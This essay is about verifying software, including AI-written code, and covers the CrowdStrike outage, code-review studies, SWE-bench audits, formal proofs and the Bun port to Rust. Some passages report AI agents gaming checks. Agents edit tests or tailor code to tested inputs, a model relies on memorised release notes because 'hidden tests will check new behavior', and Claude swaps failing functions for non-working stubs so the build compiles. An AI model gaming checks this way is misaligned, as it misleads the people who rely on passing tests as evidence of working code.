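User feedback works much less well if users can't see the fault or don't mind it. If two simultaneous requests give a customer €80 in refunds on a €50 order, that customer is unlikely to complain. A customer who gets €10 too little might, so the shop hears far more about underpayments than overpayments. If the service rounds every refund down by a cent, probably nobody will notice.

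Silent data corruption is similar, but harder to undo. A faulty update might overwrite some customers' payment records, and the shop might not discover this until an auditor asks for them months later. By then the backups may contain the damaged records too. Returning to the old program would stop further damage but wouldn't recover the lost records.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to security holes, because it covers inputs that arrive in ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for the one input that causes a failure. A service could handle a billion ordinary requests correctly and still have a hole that lets anybody read other customers' orders. The first person to find the hole may sell the information instead of reporting it, and rolling back the software doesn't recover stolen data.

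User feedback is a poor way to find rare but catastrophic faults. If a medical pump gives a fatal dose once in a million uses, the manufacturer gets its first useful bug report only after a patient has died, and even withdrawing the faulty version immediately would be too late to prevent that death.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells a security product, Falcon, part of which runs in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows machines, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. The outage caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and elsewhere.

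CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature that the company added in February 2024 to detect a new kind of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The July update contained the first rule that needed the 21st value. When Falcon tried to read that value, it read past the end of the array, and Windows crashed.

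Several checks could have found the mismatch earlier:

- The automated tests consisted of 12 cases, and all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the value.
- In March, the feature passed a stress test on a range of operating systems and workloads, again with a test rule that matched any value.
- Four earlier updates for the feature, released in March and April, worked as expected. None of them used the 21st field.
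- A validation program checked the July update before its release, but it assumed that Falcon would receive 21 values.

The earlier updates show that a clean record can mislead. If only a tenth of the machines later affected by the outage had been using the feature since early March, they would have accumulated about 2.8 billion hours without this crash. A naive use of the 3/n rule would then put the failure rate near one in a billion per hour. But none of the feature's rules had required the 21st value during that time, so those hours did not test the condition that caused the July crash.

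A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage. The fault was easy to see and appeared quickly, so the first few hundred machines would have revealed it. CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company put new code through unit, integration, performance and stress tests, then released it to its own machines and to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update skipped the staged release because it contained configuration data instead of code, and customers could not delay it.

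Rollback also had limits, because withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it yet but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. CrowdStrike could not report until 29 July that the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of what it had been before the update.

CrowdStrike could have prevented the crash without a functional specification of Falcon, which would have had to define what counts as an attack. Not reading outside an array is a requirement for any program, and the rule that the code must supply as many values as the definition lists fits in one sentence. The company has since added checks of this rule at compile time and at run time. It has also written tests that use every field and introduced staged releases for this kind of update.

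### When it makes sense to rely on tests and users

Despite such failures, checking software this way is a reasonable choice for many companies. Staged release and rollback greatly reduce the harm faults do. Suppose an online shop has 100,000 sessions an hour and a new version breaks the checkout in one session out of 100. If the shop releases the version to everyone and takes a day to fix it, 24,000 sessions fail. If it releases the version to 2% of users and withdraws it after an hour, 20 sessions fail.

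This also weakens the case for a formal specification. In the earlier example, cheap proofs brought the cost of verifying the price calculator down to €90,500, slightly less than the €100,000 in losses it would avoid. If staged release with rollback cuts the loss per fault from €20,000 to €2,000, the avoided losses fall to €10,000, and verification is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

Frequent releases also make faults easier to find, because an engineer may have only one change since yesterday to check, rather than the thousands in a release that contains six months of work. In @Scale (2021), Facebook engineers describe bugs as an unpreventable part of software development and argue for tools that catch them early. Their release system could handle more than 100,000 deployments a week.

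Tests and users also reveal things that a proof would miss. A test against the real bank might show that the bank stops recognizing refund numbers after 24 hours, and users can object to a customer list that puts "Zimmer" before "de Vries" even if the sorting routine has been proved correct.

The calculation is different for the payment kernel, because its faults are rare enough that a small trial will probably miss them, and the shop can't always get the money back afterwards. It also changes when somebody else bears the loss. CrowdStrike may have had good commercial reasons for sending out security updates quickly, since attackers don't wait for a staged release, but the hospitals had no say in how it tested the updates.

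## What changes when an AI system writes the program?

If a coding agent writes the refund service, customers can still complain and the shop can still go back to an old version. The checks before release change more, because they relied on a programmer who had worked out what each part of the code should do and a colleague who had enough time to read it.

### Review at twice the volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about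 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
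| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Because the total number of changes tripled, people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Even so, He and colleagues found no sign of damage in the merge and revert rates. Engineers still merged most pull requests, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change decreased slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

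This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the agents had regularly broken the product in ways that people noticed within days, engineers would have reverted more changes. But engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than repair it. A service could refund €80 on some €50 orders for months without anyone reverting the change that caused it. When fewer people read the code closely, they are less likely to notice such a fault, so hidden faults could accumulate while the revert rate stays flat.

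He et al. similarly note that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without data from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by the agents.

This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, and review may have changed differently elsewhere. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91%. Those reviewers seem to have slowed down instead of approving changes with little scrutiny.

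### The intent gap

Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The gap existed long before AI, but human programmers narrow it by knowing the business and talking to people. A programmer who wonders whether a voucher counts as payment can ask a manager. An AI agent may ask too, but it often just picks a likely reading and carries on. Lahiri argues that the resulting mistakes are harder to catch than human ones, because generated code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests even when it does the wrong thing.

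The gap also matters after the code exists. Suppose a reviewer notices that the service pays out vouchers in cash. If a colleague wrote that code, the reviewer can ask whether it was deliberate and learn something the code doesn't contain. An agent will also answer, but if it starts a new session with only the code, it can at best give a plausible reason for what the code does, even if nobody ever made a decision about vouchers.

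This loss is easy to exaggerate, since human programmers also forget their reasons and change jobs. A team can keep its prompts and the logs of its agents' sessions, which would be a fuller record than most programmers leave. If the prompts never mention vouchers, the reviewer at least learns that the question is still open.

Reviewers seem to want more explanation of AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how likely they were to accept a change without requesting further explanation if it had passed the automated checks. For documentation updates, 85.4% were likely to accept a human's change and 66.9% an AI system's. For added tests, the figures were 79.5% and 61.5%. Both kinds of change are fairly harmless, and the gap may be larger for riskier ones. However, people under pressure can behave differently from how they answer a survey. At the company that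 He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the large increase in AI-written code.

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Many teams have the agent write the tests as well. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. An agent whose program keeps one copy of each number will probably also write a test that expects one copy of each. That test will pass, so a user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely gets no warning.

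In the experiment by Knight and Leveson, separate programmers made some of the same mistakes, and one would expect a single model to share even more of them with itself. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured part of this effect:

1. Five language models wrote ten solutions each to short Python tasks from three public collections.
2. For each task, the researchers kept one faulty solution if there was one. They preferred faults that few of the collection's own tests exposed, and dropped any solution that failed more than half of them.
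3. The same model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation after the faulty code or in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description.
4. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. In a related comparison, each model wrote tests from the faulty code with and without the description. The description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points, so the models made little use of it once they had seen the code. Asking them to reason step by step first didn't solve the problem.

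A team looking at the usual statistics would not have noticed the difference, because the tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code in both workflows. The tests often triggered the faulty behaviour but checked for the wrong output.

The models were mostly small and the tasks were short, so the percentages may not carry over to a current frontier model working on a large program. Either way, a team can easily reduce the problem by having the tests written first, in a separate session. But tests written this way still missed three quarters of the faults, and a separate session can't prevent a misreading caused by the description itself.

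Studies of real projects suggest that many agent-written tests check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) analysed 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak or no explicit checks of the result. A test without such a check can still catch a crash, but not a wrong result. The figure may overstate the problem, because Banik classified the changes by syntax, and a change to part of a file can rely on checks elsewhere in it.

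*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at changes AI agents wrote that were meant to speed up slow code. For 28 merged fixes that came with tests, the researchers ran those tests on the old code. In 17 cases the tests passed there too, so they gave no evidence that the fix had worked.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It uses mutation testing, in which researchers make small deliberate changes to a program and count how many the tests detect. This is a good measure of whether the tests would fail if somebody later broke the code, but it assumes that the present code is correct. If the program and its test both keep one copy of each duplicate, the test will detect most changes to that behaviour and score well, even though the user wanted something else. In the two projects with AI-written tests, the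 agent's code and its tests were nearly always in the same commit, the arrangement Konstantinou and colleagues warn about.

### When passing the tests is the goal

A coding agent typically keeps revising its code until the tests pass. This makes the agent far more productive, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the program is correct.

Suppose that each attempt at a difficult task has a 2% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong in a way that the tests miss. A programmer who makes one attempt will usually see the tests fail and know the program is wrong. An agent that makes up to a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly get a pass, but the passing program will be wrong two times out of three. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since agents learn from failures. But agents can also make matters worse by writing code that works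 only for the tested inputs or, if they have permission, by editing the tests.

The best evidence on how reliably passing tests indicates a correct program comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the code and a user's description of a fault, and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests based on the project's fix. Some of these tests fail before the patch and must pass after it, while the others check that the patch broke nothing else. The model doesn't see the tests, so it has less opportunity to tailor its patch to them than an ordinary coding agent has.

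OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.
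- In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for extra functionality. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 138 problems are an unrepresentative sample, because models fail more often when the tests are unfair. But the flawed ones among them make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

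OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the problems and solutions. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it using information from the project's release notes that it had retained from training, and its reasoning contained the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The patch passed because of that information, which the model could not have worked out from the request.

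OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too in July 2026. Models' best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 445 problems in the same depth.

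As specifications, tests that are too narrow or too wide are unsound, because they reject correct programs. SWE-bench Pro also had incomplete tests, which let unfinished fixes pass. These benchmarks are among the most closely examined test suites, and OpenAI paid engineers to screen the problems in SWE-bench Verified in advance. An ordinary company's tests have probably been checked much less.

Shen and colleagues also looked for wrong patches among those that pass. They wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, called SWE-ABS, and report that these reject 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests.

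For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests how much such judgements vary. Even after adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

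Not all the rejected patches were wrong. Many were rejected for code quality, such as verbose code or a breach of the project's conventions, though others broke other code or failed to fix the fault. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But all 265 patches passed the tests, including the ones that didn't fix the fault.

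### Prompts and specification files

An agent usually works from a prompt, which may be a single sentence, along with the existing code and any standing instructions the team has written. In spec-driven development, the agent first expands a short request into a list of requirements, then a design and a list of tasks. The user can correct these documents before the agent writes any code. The best-known tools for this are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro.

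Lahiri credits Spec Kit with improving traceability, the ability to follow code back to the requirement behind it. The files should also help with the intent gap. A manager who reads "Vouchers count as payment" can object before the service exists. A reviewer can compare the code with the files, and an agent that changes the service next year can read what the service's users wanted instead of inferring it from the code.

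But the files are still prose, with the same weakness as the prose requirements that the safety standards accept. The sentence "Customers who return an unopened item within 30 days get the full price back" doesn't settle whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery, or whether they end when the customer posts the parcel or the warehouse receives it. Until somebody decides, several different programs fit the sentence, and a machine can't check the service against it.

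Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe the problem with sets of programs. Let U be the set of all programs that would satisfy the user. A program p is correct if it belongs to U, but no machine can test this, because U exists only in the user's mind. The user's description doesn't help, since it has no formal meaning. A formal specification s does define a set of programs, written ⟦s⟧, and for a suitable language a verifier can test whether p belongs to it. If the description is good and s captures it faithfully, we can expect that:

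> U ⊆ ⟦s⟧

s is sound because it accepts every program the user would accept. It may also accept programs the user would reject, because people leave things out of their descriptions. Councilman and colleagues give the example of a request to create a file at a certain location. The request omits the file's contents, its owner and who may read it, and the user may care about all three.

One remedy is a restricted language that reads almost like English but has an exact meaning. The user confirms a request in this language, and a verifier checks the generated code against it. Researchers built such a system for Ansible, a language for setting up servers. In tests on 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Ansible programs do a limited range of things, such as installing packages and editing files, so designing such a language for all software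 would be much harder.

A language model can also judge whether code matches a specification file. This is useful, but it is a form of review. Another model, or the same one on another day, may interpret the sentence about returns differently.

### Fifty-seven formal contracts

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tried the opposite arrangement, giving the models formal contracts and no prose description of the task. They used a method in which a developer starts with a contract for a whole routine and splits it into smaller contracts until each one needs only a few simple statements. They took 57 of these small contracts from 15 existing routines, including some for bank accounts, and gave each one to four models ten times. The KeY verifier then tried to prove that the resulting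 Java code met the contract.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with KeY verifying 78.95% of its 570 results. The researchers counted 80.70% as correct, because KeY couldn't handle one kind of correct recursive call. The other three models reached between 72.63% and 74.91%. An older synthesis method without AI solved 6 of the 57 tasks.

The 80.70% is almost the same as the best score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI published its audit, 80.9%, but the tasks are too different to compare the models' skill. A few lines of Java are much easier to write than a patch for a large project, although the models in Karlsruhe had only one attempt and no feedback from the verifier. It is more useful to compare the results that passed. A patch that passes the tests in SWE-bench may still be wrong, and people have to read it to find out, whereas code that KeY has verified meets its contract. All the wrong results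 in Karlsruhe failed verification, so nobody would have used them by mistake.

The failures were also fairly harmless. Of the 643 failed runs across all four models, 261 produced no code. In another 87, the code was correct but KeY could not prove it, which wastes time but doesn't put a fault into the program.

The contracts that make this possible came from earlier case studies, so people had already written the specifications. Nobody has done this for most of the software that agents now write, and whether AI systems can do it instead is a separate question.

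### Cheaper tests and cheaper review

One could reply that AI reduces the work of checking programs as well as writing them. A team that never had time to write tests can now have hundreds, and AI can review every change within minutes. On this view, the company that He and colleagues studied replaced scarce human reviewers with plentiful automated ones, and its flat revert rate suggests that this worked.

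Shen and colleagues tested how good such reviewers are. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, which develops a tool that uses AI review, but their results do not favour AI review. They collected 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a manual check, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort. The models received the user's description of the fault and could read the code and run their own tests.

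Each review cost about 9 cents with Opus, the largest model, and less than half a cent with Haiku, the smallest. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted between 65% and 78%. False alarms were rare, with the models rejecting a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews across all settings.

For a few cents, an AI reviewer can catch about half of the faults that got past the tests. About 17% of passing Django patches are wrong, judged by the SWE-ABS tests. If a team merged only the patches that Opus accepted at high effort, that share would fall to about 9%. Any team that now merges such patches unread should add this review. But 9% is still far too high for the payment kernel, and a second review by the same model would probably miss many of the same faults.

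AI can also help check the tests. OpenAI writes that models made it practical to find flaws in SWE-bench Pro that would once have cost too much to look for. The AI agents did less well with tests that check too little, naming this as the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. These tests tend to be harder to notice than overly strict ones because they don't make good patches fail, so somebody has to know what they should have checked.

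The same difficulty limits how far better reviewers can help. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the user's description may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. A reviewer who accepted one of those patches may have read the description correctly. To do better, the reviewer would have needed to ask the person who wrote the description.

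## What can be proved about a program whose purpose nobody has specified?

A company can prove a lot about a program without asking anybody what it is for. No shop wants its refund service to crash, whatever its policy on refunds. If the service replaces an older one, the shop can require the new one to behave the same way. The data it exchanges with browsers and banks mostly follows published standards that specify how to read and write it.

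### Turning a fuzzing harness into a theorem

Memory safety, freedom from crashes and termination are generic properties, but they need a little interpretation. A refund service, for example, should never terminate, so the useful property is that every request eventually gets an answer. A database that detects corruption in its records should probably stop. But these decisions are much the same for thousands of programs, and nobody has to interview the users to make them.

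Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of this kind for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote them in a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzzing harnesses. For a library that reads images, a harness might look like this:

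```
harness(data):
    image := decode(data)
    if image is not empty:
        resize(image, 100, 100)
    exit normally
```

To get a theorem from the harness, one needs to replace the fuzzer's generated file with a variable that stands for any file. In outline, the method works like this:

1. A compiler turns the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, an open standard for processors.
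2. A mathematical model defines what each RISC-V instruction does and how the Linux operating system responds to the program's requests.
3. The theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
4. Claude writes a proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, the part that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. A proof covers them all because it is derived from the program's steps without running them. The theorem also requires the program to exit, so proving it rules out endless loops.

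According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, each corresponding to a fuzz test, in a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical one has around 600,000 lines. As with the xv6 proof, nobody needs to read them.

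The specifications took little work to write because other people had written the harnesses years earlier for a different purpose. Whoever writes a harness decides which functions to call and in what order, and those decisions are most of what a person must supply for this kind of theorem.

### What the proofs found and what they leave out

A proof attempt fails if the program can crash, so the work also turned up bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several that had survived years of testing:

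- A counter could drop below zero during decompression, after which the program might write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on a file of almost 64 MB, on a machine with more than 2 GB of memory available.
- One program read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of file operations.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a user get around a restriction on loading files.

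The image decoder shows why a proof can find a bug that a fuzzer misses. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because they can run more of them, so they would hardly ever generate a 64 MB file, let alone the one that triggers the bug. The theorem has to hold for that file as well as for small ones.

Claude also patched the bugs it found and formally verified the patched versions. For those libraries, the theorem is about the patched code, so it doesn't help users until the maintainers accept the patch and users install it.

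Category Labs, which is verifying its implementation of the Monad blockchain, reports a similar experience on a smaller scale. A proof about its C++ code exposed undefined behaviour (an operation whose effect the language doesn't define) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. This is the company's account of its own code, but the finding is plausible because a proof has to account for lines that a reviewer might skip as harmless.

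Anthropic states several limits. The programs run on a single thread, so the proofs don't cover faults that depend on two things happening at once, like the simultaneous refund requests. Each program is statically linked (it contains all the library code it uses) and runs with a fixed amount of memory in the model of Linux. If that model is inaccurate, the proof may not apply to a real machine.

A mistake in the compiler can't invalidate a proof about compiled code, but each proof covers only one RISC-V program, and most phones and servers use Arm or Intel-type processors. Most memory errors come from the source code and would show up on any processor, so a RISC-V proof is good evidence that the Arm version is also free of them, though it doesn't prove it.

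The theorem also covers only the code that the harness calls. If a library has 40 functions and its harness calls three, the other 37 may contain any number of bugs. Claude also failed completely on some targets. Anthropic is publishing their specifications, along with the proofs for the targets that needed no changes to the code, and has invited outsiders to check the material. Anyone can rerun those proofs without trusting Anthropic's opinion of its own model. Outsiders have less material to check for the targets that needed patches.

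A program that never crashes can still produce the wrong output. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file, or rejected every file as invalid, could be proved never to crash, and the proof would be easier than for a real decoder.

Some harnesses check a little more than crashes. The theorem rules out failed assertions, so a programmer who adds an assertion about the result gets a theorem about the result. One such assertion is that converting data to JSON, a common text format, and back returns the original. Anthropic uses this example to explain property-based testing, in which a developer states a general property and a tool tries to find inputs that break it. The property can almost be guessed from the names of the two conversion functions. But it is weak, because two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it.

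Even a theorem that only rules out crashes would have been valuable to CrowdStrike's customers. The company's tests all had a wildcard in the 21st field, but a theorem about every possible update would have covered the first update without one. The present method couldn't have proved such a theorem, because Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel and the method is for single-threaded Linux programs.

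### An older program as the specification

When a program replaces an older one, programmers can use the old program as the specification. An equivalence proof shows that the two produce the same output:

> For every valid input x, new(x) = old(x).

Suppose the old refund service keeps a list of all refunds for an order and adds them up whenever it needs the total. The new one stores only a running total, which is faster. The proof needs a condition that links the two programs' data: `total` in the new service equals the sum of `list` in the old one. It then goes through the operations:

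1. For a new order, the list is empty and the total is 0, so the condition holds.
2. When the services approve a refund of r, one adds r to its list and the other adds r to its total. If the condition held before, it holds afterwards.
3. When a manager asks how much the shop has refunded, one service returns the sum of its list and the other returns its total. By the condition, the answers are the same.

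The proof contains nothing about vouchers or return periods, so it would be valid even if the shop's managers completely disagreed about what the service should do.

The best-known result of this kind concerns the CompCert compiler, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Roughly, its developers proved that the compiled program behaves like the source program. They proved this once, about the compiler, and the proof applies to every program compiled with it. An AI system that translates code offers no such general guarantee. It may translate one file perfectly and make a mistake in the next, so each translation needs its own proof.

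The word "valid" in the definition can also be hard to interpret. In C, an ordinary whole number usually has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a program adds 1 to that maximum, the C language doesn't define the result. In Python, whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that a model therefore can't translate such an addition exactly without knowing what the original developer intended. The developer may have known that the numbers would stay small, or may have checked that their compiler makes the result wrap around to the most negative number and relied on that elsewhere.

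A shop that counts refunds in cents would reach the limit at about €21.5 million. Somebody has to decide whether an order's total can get that high. If it can't, that upper bound becomes a precondition and the problem disappears. This decision is much smaller than specifying the whole service, but the old code doesn't contain the answer.

A new program proved equivalent to an old one also has the old one's faults. If the old service rounds every refund down by a cent, the new one has to do the same, and a version that rounds correctly can't be proved equivalent. The company may want this, for instance if its accounting software relies on the missing cent. Otherwise somebody has to list the exceptions to equivalence, and each exception is a small piece of functional specification.

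Few companies attempt such proofs. It takes much less work to use the old program as a test oracle and compare the two programs' results on, say, last month's refund requests, though this doesn't test requests unlike last month's.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) how Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves much of memory management to the programmer, and Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because its code used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. In the safe part of Rust, the compiler rejects most code with these errors or inserts the clean-up automatically.

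So the Bun team wanted a generic property and everything else to stay the same. The team needed the new version to behave the same way wherever the old one worked. Strict equivalence would have been the wrong specification, because it would have required the new version to crash wherever the old one did.

Nobody proved that the port of Bun behaves like the original. The team judged it by Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million assertions. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run on Bun, so they don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because the same suite could check whether the new program conformed to the old one.

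The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. Claude did it in 11 days, with up to 64 instances working at once. One instance wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing the changes but not the writer's reasoning. When the test suite first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and by 14 May 2026 the suite passed on all six platforms.

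The intermediate goals were also specifications, and some were too weak. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compiled but did none of the real work. This stopped only after he changed the instructions to the reviewing instances.

Compiling in Rust also didn't guarantee memory safety everywhere. In one case, the new code passed memory to a C library, and Rust freed it before the library had used it. The code compiled, but a reviewing instance caught the mistake. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" for operations the compiler can't check, and Sumner chose to translate closely first and reduce the unsafe code later.

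Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner, quoted by Willison, says it starts 10% faster on Linux and that few users noticed any other difference. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the port's success. But a change that broke common behaviour would have been hard to hide in a product with so many users. Rare faults could still have gone unnoticed, as in any staged release.

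Passing the suite does not prove that the Rust version is equivalent to the Zig version. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that no finite set of tests can distinguish correct code from code that is merely plausible. The suite also carries over any fault in its expected results. If the Zig version gave a slightly wrong answer and somebody recorded it in a test, the Rust version had to give the same answer to pass.

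Tests can also miss slowness, as a less careful rewrite shows. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examines an AI-written Rust version of the database SQLite, with 576,000 lines of code. The rewrite passes all its tests, but looking up a row by its key in a table of 100 rows takes 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long as the 0.09 milliseconds SQLite takes. An equivalence proof that compared only outputs would also have missed this, because the rewrite returns the right row. Database users care about speed, so anyone who uses an old program as the specification has to decide which of its properties the new one must match.

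The approach depends on how well tested the old program is. Willison notes that when the developers of the browser Ladybird used AI to port their JavaScript engine to Rust, they started with fairly self-contained parts that had extensive tests. A company whose old refund service has twelve tests can still compare outputs, but it would first have to collect a good range of inputs.

### Published standards

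Many programs contain parts that must follow a public standard, such as a network protocol, a file format or a processor's instruction set. The people who wrote the standard have already decided much of what the program should do. The proofs for the 123 libraries rely on one such standard, RISC-V, which defines what each instruction does, so the model of the processor can be checked against an independent definition.

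Most standards are written in prose, and somebody still has to formalise them, as 3DGen's agents did for 20 network formats. But one formal version can serve every program that reads the format. Thousands of companies can then share the cost, which may make the work reasonable even if no single company would pay for it alone.

How much a standard settles varies even within one format. DEFLATE is the compression method used in PNG images and most ZIP files. The standard defines exactly what a compressed file expands to, so a decompressor has a complete functional specification for valid files. A compressor has more freedom, because many different compressed files expand to the same data. The natural requirement for it is:

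> decompress(compress(x)) = x

DEFLATE allows a file to include uncompressed data. A compressor that stores everything uncompressed therefore satisfies both the standard and this equation, even though it makes every file slightly larger. To exclude it, somebody has to specify how small the result should be, because the standard has no such requirement.

Standards can also leave gaps on purpose. The JSON standard recommends that each name occur only once in an object, but doesn't specify what a program must do if a name is repeated. Suppose a refund request contains `amount` twice, first as 10 and then as 1000. The part of the shop's system that checks the refund limit might read the first value, and the part that pays might read the second. The customer would then get €1,000, even though both parts conform to the standard.

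Standards also often leave out hostile input. A ZIP file of a few hundred bytes can list its uncompressed size as several billion gigabytes. A program that tries to reserve that much memory will crash, even if it correctly expands every file whose listed size is accurate. So a program proved to follow the standard still needs the generic proofs.

Standards define how the refund service communicates with other systems, including how it reads a web request, encrypts a connection and writes a message to the bank, but no standard covers the shop's policy on vouchers.

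### What it costs not to know the rule

Generic properties, old programs and standards leave out the rules specific to a new program. An Anthropic study of logic bugs gives some idea of how much harder it is to find faults without knowing such a rule. A logic bug is a violation of an invariant that the software should maintain, often one that nobody has written down. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers collected 21 known bugs from four open-source projects: nine from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one).

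The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the fix. It had to work out the violated invariant itself in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as found if one of them made the faulty and fixed versions behave differently. Each method had three runs per bug.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the invariant |
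|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
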